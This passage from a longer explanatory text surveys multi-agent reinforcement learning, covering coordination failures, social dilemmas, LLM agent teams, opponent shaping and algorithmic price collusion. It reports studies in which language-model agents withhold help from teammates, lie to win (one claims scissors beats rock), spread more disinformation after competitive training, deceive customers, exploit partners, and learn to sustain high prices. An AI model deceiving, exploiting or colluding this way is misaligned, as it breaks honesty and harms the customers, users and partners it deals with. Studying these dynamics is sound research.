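Optimistic agents can also ignore penalties they should avoid. In another test, two simulated predators had to catch a randomly moving prey, and lost 50 if they collided or one attacked without support. Over the last 1,000 test trials, distributed Q-learners received 6,109 penalties, hysteretic learners 3,333, and plain Q-learners 2,325. Distributed Q-learners caught the prey about 25 times per trial, and hysteretic learners about 40 times. Plain Q-learners caught it least often, so their low number of penalties partly reflects excessive caution.

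Optimism does not solve the problem of conventions either. Claus and Boutilier tested agents that rated each action by the best reward it could bring. In the penalty game, both outer actions then looked equally good, and the agents did poorly because they could not agree on one. When the agents instead multiplied the best reward by the estimated probability that the partner would play the matching action, they reached a best outcome every time. This method requires agents to observe each other's actions.

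### The same failure in deep learning

Larger models do not remove the problem, because it comes from averaging over partners' behaviour. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a test in which two agents move through a small grid. Their reward is highest at one position, but each loses 10 if the other strays from it. Standard policy-gradient learners tended to settle at a safer position with a lower reward, while learners using an optimistic version of the update reached the highest-reward position more reliably.

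Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, studied MAPPO, a widely used policy-gradient method in which agents share a value estimate during training but act separately. In one of their tasks, two agents must push a boulder together, and both receive a penalty if only one pushes. In most of their games, the average update initially pointed away from the best outcome. Some training runs still failed after they changed the rewards so that the average update pointed toward that outcome.

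The remaining failures came from unlucky combinations of actions. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each choose A or B. Both earn 12 if both choose A, and both earn 2 if both choose B. If they differ, the one that chose B earns 6 and the other earns nothing. With a partner that picks at random, A earns 6 on average and B earns 4, so the agents should learn A. But if both pick at random for a batch of four rounds, there is a 32% chance that they never choose A together, and A then appears worthless. This can happen even when both agents have tried each action exactly twice.

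Corrado and Hanna let a central controller choose joint actions that were underrepresented in the data. Over 100 training runs per task, this raised the success rate by 19 percentage points in the boulder task, 15 in a grid task and 10 in a foraging task. The agents need the controller only during training, but the number of joint actions it has to track grows exponentially with the number of agents.

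The structure of the task can matter even when the algorithms stay the same. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) simulated a system with four deteriorating components, each with its own maintenance agent, and varied how many components had to work for the system to run. Each agent has a clear reason to maintain its own component if all four are needed, but if one is enough, the value of a repair depends on what the other agents do, and the team has to avoid both duplicated work and neglect.

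The system was small enough that the researchers could compute a near-optimal central plan for comparison. The decentralised methods fell short of it by an average of 0.3% when all four components were needed, and by 10.3% when one was enough, where even the best method fell short by 6.3%. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the fixed cost of starting repairs and varied the penalty for system failure. The learned policies beat optimised rules of thumb, so comparing them with those rules alone would not have revealed the shortfall.

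### Teams of language models

Language models learn conventions from their training data, which can help them coordinate without practice. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on tasks that reward picking the same option without communicating. The models often matched or beat people, but failed on questions that depended on subtle cultural context.

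Conventions are less useful when agents have to do different things, as in the door game. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) covers about 53,000 games in which models played against copies of themselves. Two copies tended to pick the same action, which helped when matching actions were rewarded and hurt when the copies had to take different roles. In pure coordination games, the models also did worse in teams than in pairs, scoring 0.12 below Nash equilibrium instead of 0.13 above it. Each team game was played only eight or nine times, so results for individual team games are uncertain.

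*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that models did worse at a cooperative game when told that their partner was the same model. The game requires players to share a code, such as a light switched on to mean "cat". Models that wrote programs to play the game often tried to derive a code from some natural ordering of the options, but disagreed about the ordering.

The stag hunt adds the risk of acting alone. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents from four model families never cooperated when they could not communicate. One-word messages helped, and "stag" appeared in 73% of those sent during cooperative rounds. Nearly half of the attempts to coordinate still failed. A message can raise an agent's estimate of $p$ in the threshold formula, but the agent still takes a loss if its partner does not follow through.

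These experiments test the choices of trained models, so they do not show what the models would learn from repeated failures. Such teams can also fail for reasons other than the penalty for miscoordination. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes teams whose members were told to maximise the group's revenue and could send each other needed information without penalty. Some models reached about 80% of the maximum, while others stayed below 20%, partly because agents withheld or delayed information that would have helped a teammate but earned them no reward.

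## Individual rewards that undercut the group

Agents that share one reward can fail by not coordinating, but agents with individual rewards can all end up worse off even when each one learns successfully. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, described earlier as a potential game whose learners settle on a bad outcome.

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
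| **Player 1: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Why independent learners defect

Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability $q$. Player 1 then earns $3q$ on average from cooperating and $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$ from defecting. Defecting pays $1+q$ more, whatever $q$ is. If $p$ is player 1's own probability of cooperating, the slope of its expected reward is

$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial p} = -(1+q) < 0,$$

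so a gradient learner moves towards defection from every starting point. Under the replicator dynamic, the log-odds of cooperating fall at the rate $1+q$. Two such learners that start out cooperating 99% of the time cooperate only 1% of the time about 6.6 units of time later.

If both players cooperate with the same probability $p$, each earns $1 + 3p - p^2$, which falls from 3 to 1 as $p$ falls from 1 to 0. Each learner's update is correct given what the other is doing. But if the other player cooperates with probability $q$, switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's own reward by $1+q$ and lowers the other player's reward by $4-q$, which is always the larger amount.

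Exploration weakens this result but does not reverse it. Under smooth Q-learning with an exploration rate of 1, each player settles into cooperating about 23% of the time, only because both still choose partly at random.

### What repetition changes

Players who meet repeatedly can base their actions on earlier rounds. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever, and neither gains by deviating if later rounds count enough. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium outcome of the repeated game, but so is permanent defection.

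Independent learners rarely find the cooperative equilibrium, because reciprocating benefits an agent only if its partner already reciprocates. Suppose both players cooperate half the time. Cooperating now lowers a player's reward by 1.5 on average, while the partner's cooperation in the next round raises the player's reward in that round by 3.5. Cooperating therefore benefits the player only if it makes the partner at least 43 percentage points more likely to cooperate next time. At the start of training, a partner's actions hardly depend on the past, so both agents learn to defect before either has learned to respond to the other.

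Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study Q-learners that remember one round and play against copies of themselves. Only three strategies are then optimal against a copy in every situation:

- *always defect*
- *grim trigger*, which cooperates only if both cooperated in the last round
- *Pavlov*, which cooperates if both did the same thing in the last round

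Tit-for-tat isn't among them. A player that defects against tit-for-tat after mutual cooperation starts an alternation in which it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. A player that retaliates after being cheated starts the same alternation. In either situation, a player that keeps cooperating instead earns 3 every round. Because the payoffs are the same in both situations, a Q-learner has no reason to cooperate in the first and retaliate in the second, except at the one discount factor where both choices are equally good.

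For Pavlov, the discount factor must exceed the gain from a single defection divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the payoffs above, that ratio is $(5-3)/(3-1) = 1$, so Pavlov never meets this condition. If defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 4 instead of 5, the threshold falls to ½.

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can move from permanent defection to Pavlov if their initial estimates are high enough. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.6, defecting forever is worth 2.5, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards that value. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is above 2.5, the agents eventually switch to cooperating. They then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation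 falls towards 4.375. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation is above 4.375, they eventually settle into cooperating every round.

The theorem also covers small amounts of exploration. But both players use the same table of estimates, so they always change strategy at the same time, which isn't guaranteed for two separate learners. And if the agents start with the estimates that purely random play produces, always defecting is the only strategy consistent with those estimates.

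### Q-learners that never settle

Q-learners without memory can also escape mutual defection, though not by reciprocating. *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) analysed all types of two-player, two-action games except those with tied payoffs. Its agents use the one-state form of Q-learning, with a learning rate so small that learning is deterministic.

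They sort games by their equilibria, and then by whether some pure strategy profile gives both players a higher payoff than the equilibrium does. If a game has several equilibria, they use the one with the lowest payoff for this comparison.

| Class | Equilibria | Does a profile pay both players more? | Example | Does Q-learning settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | one mixed | no | matching pennies | yes |
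| 1b | one mixed | yes | "spoiled child" | never |
| 2a | two pure, one mixed | no | "Bach or Stravinsky" | yes |
| 2b | two pure, one mixed | yes | chicken | depends on the start |
| 3a | one pure, with a dominant action | no | "deadlock" | yes |
| 3b | one pure, with a dominant action | yes | prisoner's dilemma | depends on the start |

A *dominant* action earns a player a higher reward than any other action, whatever the other player does. Gradient learners always end up playing it in class 3b, so it is surprising that Q-learners fail to settle on it.

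This happens because an agent corrects its estimate for its preferred action far more often than its estimate for the other action. With 10% exploration, an agent plays its preferred action 95% of the time, because half of its random moves also land on that action. Wunder and colleagues use payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If the agents ignore future rewards, the cycle runs as follows.

1. *Both cooperate.* Cooperating earns 2.85 on average and defecting 3.85. An agent soon learns the 2.85, but its estimate for defecting starts lower and rises slowly, because it seldom defects.
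2. *One defects.* When player 1's estimate for defecting overtakes the other, player 1 starts to defect. Player 2's cooperation now earns only 0.15, and its estimate falls quickly until it meets the one for defecting.
3. *Both hesitate.* Neither agent now has a clear favourite. They switch rapidly between mutual cooperation and defection by player 1 alone, while player 2's estimates drift down.
4. *The exploited agent retaliates.* Player 2's estimates eventually fall so low that defecting looks better to it whatever player 1 does. Player 1's estimates then fall too, until both agents prefer cooperating again.

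Agents with high enough estimates leave mutual defection because they update the estimate for defecting often, and it drops quickly towards 1.15. The estimate for cooperating is out of date and too high, so cooperating soon looks better. If both estimates equal $Q$, the one for defecting falls at the rate $0.95(Q - 1.15)$ and the one for cooperating at $0.05(Q - 0.15)$, so the estimate for defecting falls faster whenever $Q$ is above about 1.21. Agents whose estimates start below that level stay at mutual defection.

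In the simulated prisoner's dilemma, the cycle was chaotic, and the two agents earned about 2.75 and 2.45 a round, compared with 1 for gradient learners. With less exploration, the estimate for defecting stays out of date for longer, so the periods of cooperation last longer, roughly in proportion to $1/\epsilon$. Neither agent responds to the other's behaviour on purpose, and a learner that kept both estimates up to date would defect, but a designer could easily mistake this for agents that have learned to cooperate.

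### Fighting over scarce apples

In a payoff table, cooperation is a single choice. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied agents that have to learn how to cooperate or defect through long sequences of moves. Each agent was an independent deep Q-learner, with a small neural network in place of the table of estimates.

In the game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. An apple grows back after a set time. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward directly, so its only use is to remove a rival. The researchers varied the regrowth and removal times, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and measured how often each agent fired while both agents were in the game.

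The agents learned to fire more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly left each other alone. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) summarises the study as showing that independent learners converge to defection. That is too strong, since how aggressive the agents became depended on the environment.

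To check that this was a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful agents, trained where resources were plentiful, against aggressive ones, trained where they were scarce. The average rewards gave a two-by-two payoff table for each setting. Most of the settings that met their definition of a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas.

In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey, and both earn more if both are close by at the capture. Its payoff tables were similar to Gathering's, but larger neural networks made agents more cooperative in Wolfpack and more aggressive in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A payoff table doesn't show this difficulty, so it can't be used to predict how agents of different ability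 will behave. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards also defected more in both games, an effect discussed later with actions that have lasting consequences.

### Depleting a common resource

In Gathering, apples always grow back, no matter how many the agents pick. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) instead makes regrowth depend on how many apples are left nearby.

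| Apples within two squares | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of regrowth per step | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A picked apple regrows in about ten steps if the patch is otherwise full and in about 100 if only one neighbouring apple is left. A bare patch does not recover until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. An agent that leaves apples unpicked bears the whole loss itself, while everyone shares the benefit. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the task itself was not too hard.

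Twelve independent deep Q-learners did worse. The researchers tracked total harvest, equality between agents, sustainability (how late in the game agents collected their apples) and peace (how few agents were sitting out after being hit by the beam). In this experiment, a hit agent sat out for 25 steps. Training went through three phases.

For the first 900 or so games, the agents were clumsy and the stock of apples stayed healthy. Then they became efficient enough to strip the map. Their harvest reached its low point around game 1,500, when they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Each agent had become much better at finding apples, so a test of individual skill would have shown progress while the harvest fell.

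After that, the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because agents learned to hit rivals with the beam, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the stock. When only one agent had a beam, that agent guarded a small territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others. Walls that made territories easier to defend also made rewards less equal.

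This recovery isn't evidence that learning fixes such problems by itself. Late in training, using the beam gave each agent more reward than not using it, however many others used it, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. But the total harvest was highest when seven agents didn't use it.

Both studies are from 2017 and used networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. Their environments are still in use. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) uses a version of the apple commons as a test and lists over-exploitation and persistent conflict as common results when agents learn separately.

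### Language models trained on their own rewards

Language models, by contrast, have already absorbed human norms before any such training. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. Without any training in the game, the models tended to cooperate first, retaliate when provoked and forgive. This does not show that they would still do so after training on their own payoffs.

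Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested that with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against itself and learned from each player's own rewards by a policy-gradient method called multi-agent GRPO. There were three games:

- a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it
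- a game in which two players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently
- Trust-and-Split, in which players first exchange messages and then divide ten coins

In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins after each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. If the players report their hands honestly and the winner takes all the coins, they earn 100 in total, an average of 50 each. If both always demand all the coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

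All the model families ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their rewards started above the greedy level and fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but then demanded everything. This matches the calculation for gradient learners at the start of this section, and the models' cooperative habits only delayed the outcome.

A greedy learner can also take advantage of a stronger model. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to win at the larger model's expense, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

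### Competing for an audience

Markets offer another reward that each competitor can pursue at the expense of others. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sell products, campaign for candidates and post about news. For each of 1,024 items per task, the model wrote competing messages, and GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people who chose between them. One method trained the model on the winning message. A second, *text feedback*, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

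El and Zou then had GPT-4o look for harmful content in messages about new items. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
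| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons. People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 cases. But if every seller trains the same way, each goes back to winning half the time, and customers still face the additional false claims.

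Nine of the ten rates rose, most only slightly, and the trade-off is less neat than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, under different training methods. When Qwen trained only on winning sales messages, misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 15 in 1,024 pitches while its win rate hardly changed, so greater success can't explain the increase. Comparing trained with untrained models also doesn't separate the effect of competing from that of further training in general.

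Some later evidence is consistent with this. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one model deceived customers in 21% of cases before training, 23–25% after training for business results, and 17–18% after training for honesty. The paper describes this as directional evidence, not a confirmed replication.

### Sharing the reward

The most direct remedy is to give each agent the sum of all agents' rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that switches to cooperation loses $1+q$ but raises the other player's reward by $4-q$, so the total rises by $3-2q$, which is always at least 1. Gradient learners with summed rewards therefore move steadily towards cooperation.

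Half measures can go wrong. Suppose each agent counts the other's payoff with a weight $w$. Cooperating is then better when

$$w(4-q) > 1+q.$$

This holds for every $q$ only if $w$ is above ⅔. At $w = ½$, an agent prefers to cooperate when the other cooperates less than two thirds of the time, and to defect otherwise. Two such learners usually end up with one cooperating and earning nothing while the other defects and earns 5. The robots in the door game end up at different doors in the same way.

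Full reward sharing works only when every agent has the shared reward. An agent with any weight above ¼ will cooperate even with a partner that always defects. Piche and colleagues found the same weakness in Trust-and-Split. Agents trained on summed rewards earned 49.9 each when paired with each other, nearly the maximum, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6.

Since 2017, researchers have tried other additions to the reward, including a penalty for unequal outcomes (*inequity aversion*) and a bonus for influencing what other agents do. All of them require someone to control every agent's reward, which may be feasible inside one company but not between competitors.

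### Learners that account for each other's learning

An agent can instead keep its own reward and change how it learns. An ordinary policy-gradient learner treats the partner's policy $\theta_2$ as fixed. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, has the agent maximise its reward after the partner's next learning step:

$$J_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_2} J_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big).$$

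Looking ahead makes things worse in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The partner gains $1+p$ from defecting, where $p$ is player 1's probability of cooperating, so the more player 1 cooperates, the faster the partner learns to defect. Looking ahead helps only when the game repeats, because player 1 can then respond to the partner's actions so that the partner's next learning step is toward cooperation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Foerster's ordinary learners kept defecting, while the LOLA agents, to the researchers' surprise, arrived at tit-for-tat. A later method, M-FOS, shaped opponents' learning without an explicit model of them.

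LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Piche and colleagues therefore used *Advantage Alignment*, which changes only one term in the policy-gradient update. An action's *advantage* $A$ is the amount by which it does better than the player's average in that situation. Agent 1 replaces its own advantage in round $t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k,$$

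where $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. If recent rounds went well for agent 1, the sum is positive, and actions that help the partner become more likely. If they went badly, those actions become less likely.

In the prisoner's dilemma, when both players cooperate half the time, cooperating has an advantage of −0.75 for the player and +1.75 for its partner. With $\beta\gamma = 1$ and a sum of +1, the total is −0.75 + 1.75 = +1, so the player learns to cooperate. With a sum of −1, the partner's advantage is subtracted instead, so the total is −0.75 − 1.75 = −2.5 and the player learns to defect.

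The average rewards in Trust-and-Split, over eight training runs, show how this compares with the alternatives.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

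Advantage Alignment agents give up some of the gains from full cooperation to protect themselves against greedy partners, and they take some advantage of partners that always cooperate. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy gave it a higher reward.

The method is not yet reliable. In two of the eight runs the agents became greedy, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, ended with the model producing malformed text. During training, each agent also needs to know how well the other is doing, which competitors would not normally reveal. All the experiments involved two players, although *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula that adds a term for each of the other agents.

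Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate without any special update. They trained small sequence models, which choose each move from the whole history of the game, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Half the games were against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies. The agents were not given the partner's type.

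An agent has to work out its partner's strategy and adapt within the game to do well against varied partners. This makes it open to *extortion*, in which a partner arranges its responses so that cooperating is the agent's best reply, while keeping the larger share for itself. Weis and colleagues confirmed this by freezing an adaptive agent and training a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first. When they trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

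Dropping the fixed strategies or telling agents whom they were facing removed the need to adapt, and each change led to mutual defection. The kind of variety among partners also matters. When Piche and colleagues trained language models against stored earlier versions of themselves, but without the Advantage Alignment term, every run still turned greedy. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach would scale to large models, which already adapt within a conversation, but they tested only small networks in one two-player game.

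An agent that can shape its partner's learning can also use that ability for its own gain. Piche and colleagues cite ShapeLLM, another method from 2025, which steered opponents into equilibria where the shaping agent could exploit them.

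## Market rules that lead to price cycles or collusion

Competing sellers face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the other and both earn less if both do it. In a simulated market, researchers can keep the same learners and change one rule at a time, such as when sellers set their prices or what the winner of an auction pays. Some rules lead to steady high prices, some to price cycles and some to competition.

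### Two sellers that learn their prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied two Q-learning sellers that set their prices at the same time in every round. The share of customers who buy from seller $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + 1}.$$

The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Each product has quality $a = 2$, and $\mu = ¼$ measures how different the products are. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the seller's profit is $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$.

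In the single-round equilibrium, both sellers charge about 1.473. Their joint profit is highest at the monopoly price of 1.925. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives the profits at these two prices.

| | Seller 2: 1.925 | Seller 2: 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1: 1.925** | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Seller 1: 1.473** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

High prices don't last under some learning rules. For example, if both sellers start at the monopoly price and each chooses its best reply to the other's last price, they charge 1.66, 1.55, 1.51, 1.49 and 1.48 over the next five rounds, approaching the equilibrium.

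Calvano and colleagues gave their Q-learners 15 possible prices, from 1.43 to 1.97. Each seller remembered both prices from the previous round only, which gave 225 possible states. It also saw its own profit but did not know the demand formula. The exploration rate started at 100% and faded towards zero. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions per setting and stopped each one when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

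The sellers' *profit gain*, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit, averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning rate and how fast exploration faded. In the main setting it was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 per seller. Prices in that setting became constant in 64% of sessions and kept cycling in the rest, mostly between two pairs of prices.

### The response to a price cut

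High prices could mean that the sellers failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues therefore use the word *collusion* only for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding each other for keeping prices high and punishing price cuts.

To test whether sellers punished price cuts, the researchers waited until learning had finished, forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, and then let both sellers follow their learned strategies. In sessions where both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded with a price of about 1.54. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the deviating seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

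Two controls support the view that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts. The profit gain was small when sellers had no memory and so could not respond to a cut. With a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95, later punishment matters little, and the profit gain fell to 16%, close to the 12% that would result from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price.

### Punishment or incomplete learning

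Den Boer and colleagues challenged this interpretation using a version with only the two prices in the table, so that they could check every strategy. This version has at most three kinds of equilibrium: always charging the low price, grim trigger, and Pavlov, which charges the high price after both sellers charged the same price. In 1,000 runs, 41% reached Pavlov, 2.4% grim trigger and 3.6% the low price. The other 53% did not end in an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices did not come from a collusive equilibrium.

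They also found a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium. Each seller charges the low price only in the round after seller 1 undercuts seller 2. If a researcher forces seller 1 to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. Seller 1 gains 0.030 from the cut and loses 0.115 a round later. But seller 1 never responds when seller 2 undercuts it, so seller 2 could undercut forever and earn 0.368 a round instead of 0.338. Forcing each seller to deviate in turn would reveal the problem in this pair, but not necessarily in strategies with 15 prices.

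Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers with the original 15 prices and then switched learning off. They reproduced the price war after a forced cut. When they instead forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival still cut its price in 960 of the pairs, and prices then recovered in the same way. The rival's response therefore does not indicate whether the other seller tried to take customers or give them up. This alone does not rule out punishment, since a strategy could punish any departure from the usual prices.

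In 89% of the pairs, all 225 states led back to the same prices or the same price cycle. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar result in 92% of sessions. They interpreted this as sellers restarting cooperation, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that such a pair will return to its usual prices after any disturbance, whatever caused it.

The two studies disagree more sharply about whether a seller could gain by deviating. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of the new pairs, close to the original result. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best long-run plan against each seller's fixed strategy, and found that it raised profit by an average of 17.5%. Only one pair was at an equilibrium, whereas Calvano and colleagues had reported equilibrium play in about half their sessions, with an average loss of 0.2% from not playing the best reply.

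Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier calculation considered only one-step changes, after which the seller returns to its learned strategy. The training also differed. When they used the original stopping rule on five pairs, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to settle the question. Every replication described here found high prices, but the claim that punishment makes all deviations unprofitable has not held up.

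### Learning time and new rivals

Den Boer and colleagues also argue that these sellers learn too slowly for collusion to benefit them. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 165 rounds account for more than 99.9% of a seller's total discounted profit, and prices in those rounds are almost random. Learning takes at least 400,000 rounds.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms could train their sellers in a simulation first, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the learned behaviour depends on the partner. On a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price), sellers scored 0.67 with the partner they had trained with and 0.13 with a seller from a different training run. When Calvano and colleagues switched partners but let learning continue, profits also dropped sharply, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

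In the 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues note that both firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time. They think this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement, and they see no reason yet for competition authorities to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms in general.

### What raises or lowers the learned price

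Calvano and colleagues changed the market while keeping the learning rule and its settings fixed.

| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, one with half the production cost | 76% |
| Two sellers, moderate random changes in demand | 80% |
| Two sellers, larger random changes in demand | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

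More sellers and less predictable conditions lead to lower prices, although prices stay well above the competitive level. Adding sellers lowers prices partly because each one multiplies the number of states, so the sellers have less experience of each state to learn from. With three sellers, more exploration and a lower learning rate raised the profit gain to about 75%.

Results on the number of available prices have the same problem. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that scores on their price scale fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200, but they kept the training time fixed. The scores may have fallen because finer price steps make the market more competitive, or because the sellers needed more training.

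The range of prices also determines whether sellers appear to gain while they are still exploring. In the original range, even random prices average about 1.70, well above the competitive price of 1.473. Den Boer and colleagues show that if the range is centred on the competitive price, random pricing earns over a fifth less than the competitive profit.

A platform can also change its rules to encourage competition. In simulations by Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest, prices fell when an online marketplace displayed sellers more prominently for a while after they undercut their rivals.

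### The same market with other algorithms

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied short-sighted sellers that, unlike ordinary Q-learners, also work out what every other price would have earned in the same round. The sellers' prices fell to the competitive level. They keep finding that undercutting would earn more, even after they have stopped experimenting.

Asker and colleagues also found high prices when sellers updated only their value estimate for the price they charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that those sellers explored mechanically, and that sellers that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

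Other simple algorithms can reach high prices without being able to punish a rival for undercutting. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai studied sellers using an *upper confidence bound* rule, which tries the price with the highest plausible profit given the data so far. When demand is not very noisy, both sellers tend to try the same prices at the same time, so each sees how a high price performs when the other seller also charges a high price, but rarely sees how well undercutting would do. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learners keep a high price whatever happened in the previous round, and others under which they use grim trigger.

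High prices can arise even when sellers optimise successfully. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied a seller that uses a no-regret algorithm and a rival that then chooses its best fixed pattern of prices in response. Near-monopoly prices can result, although neither strategy contains a threat.

Shared learning errors can have a similar effect in financial markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies reinforcement-learning traders. According to The Decoder's *AI trading bots can independently learn to coordinate for higher profits*, one way the traders raise their joint profits is by all learning from bad experiences to avoid aggressive trades. This reduces trading and makes prices less accurate.

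It is unclear how much of this applies to real sellers. Most experiments use Q-learning, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is particularly common in actual pricing.

### When sellers take turns

Taking turns stopped the robots in the door game from colliding, but it can make prices cycle. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. If the lower price is £$p$, $6-p$ thousand customers buy, all from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the customers. The sellers take turns setting their prices, and each price must be a whole number of pounds and stays fixed for two turns.

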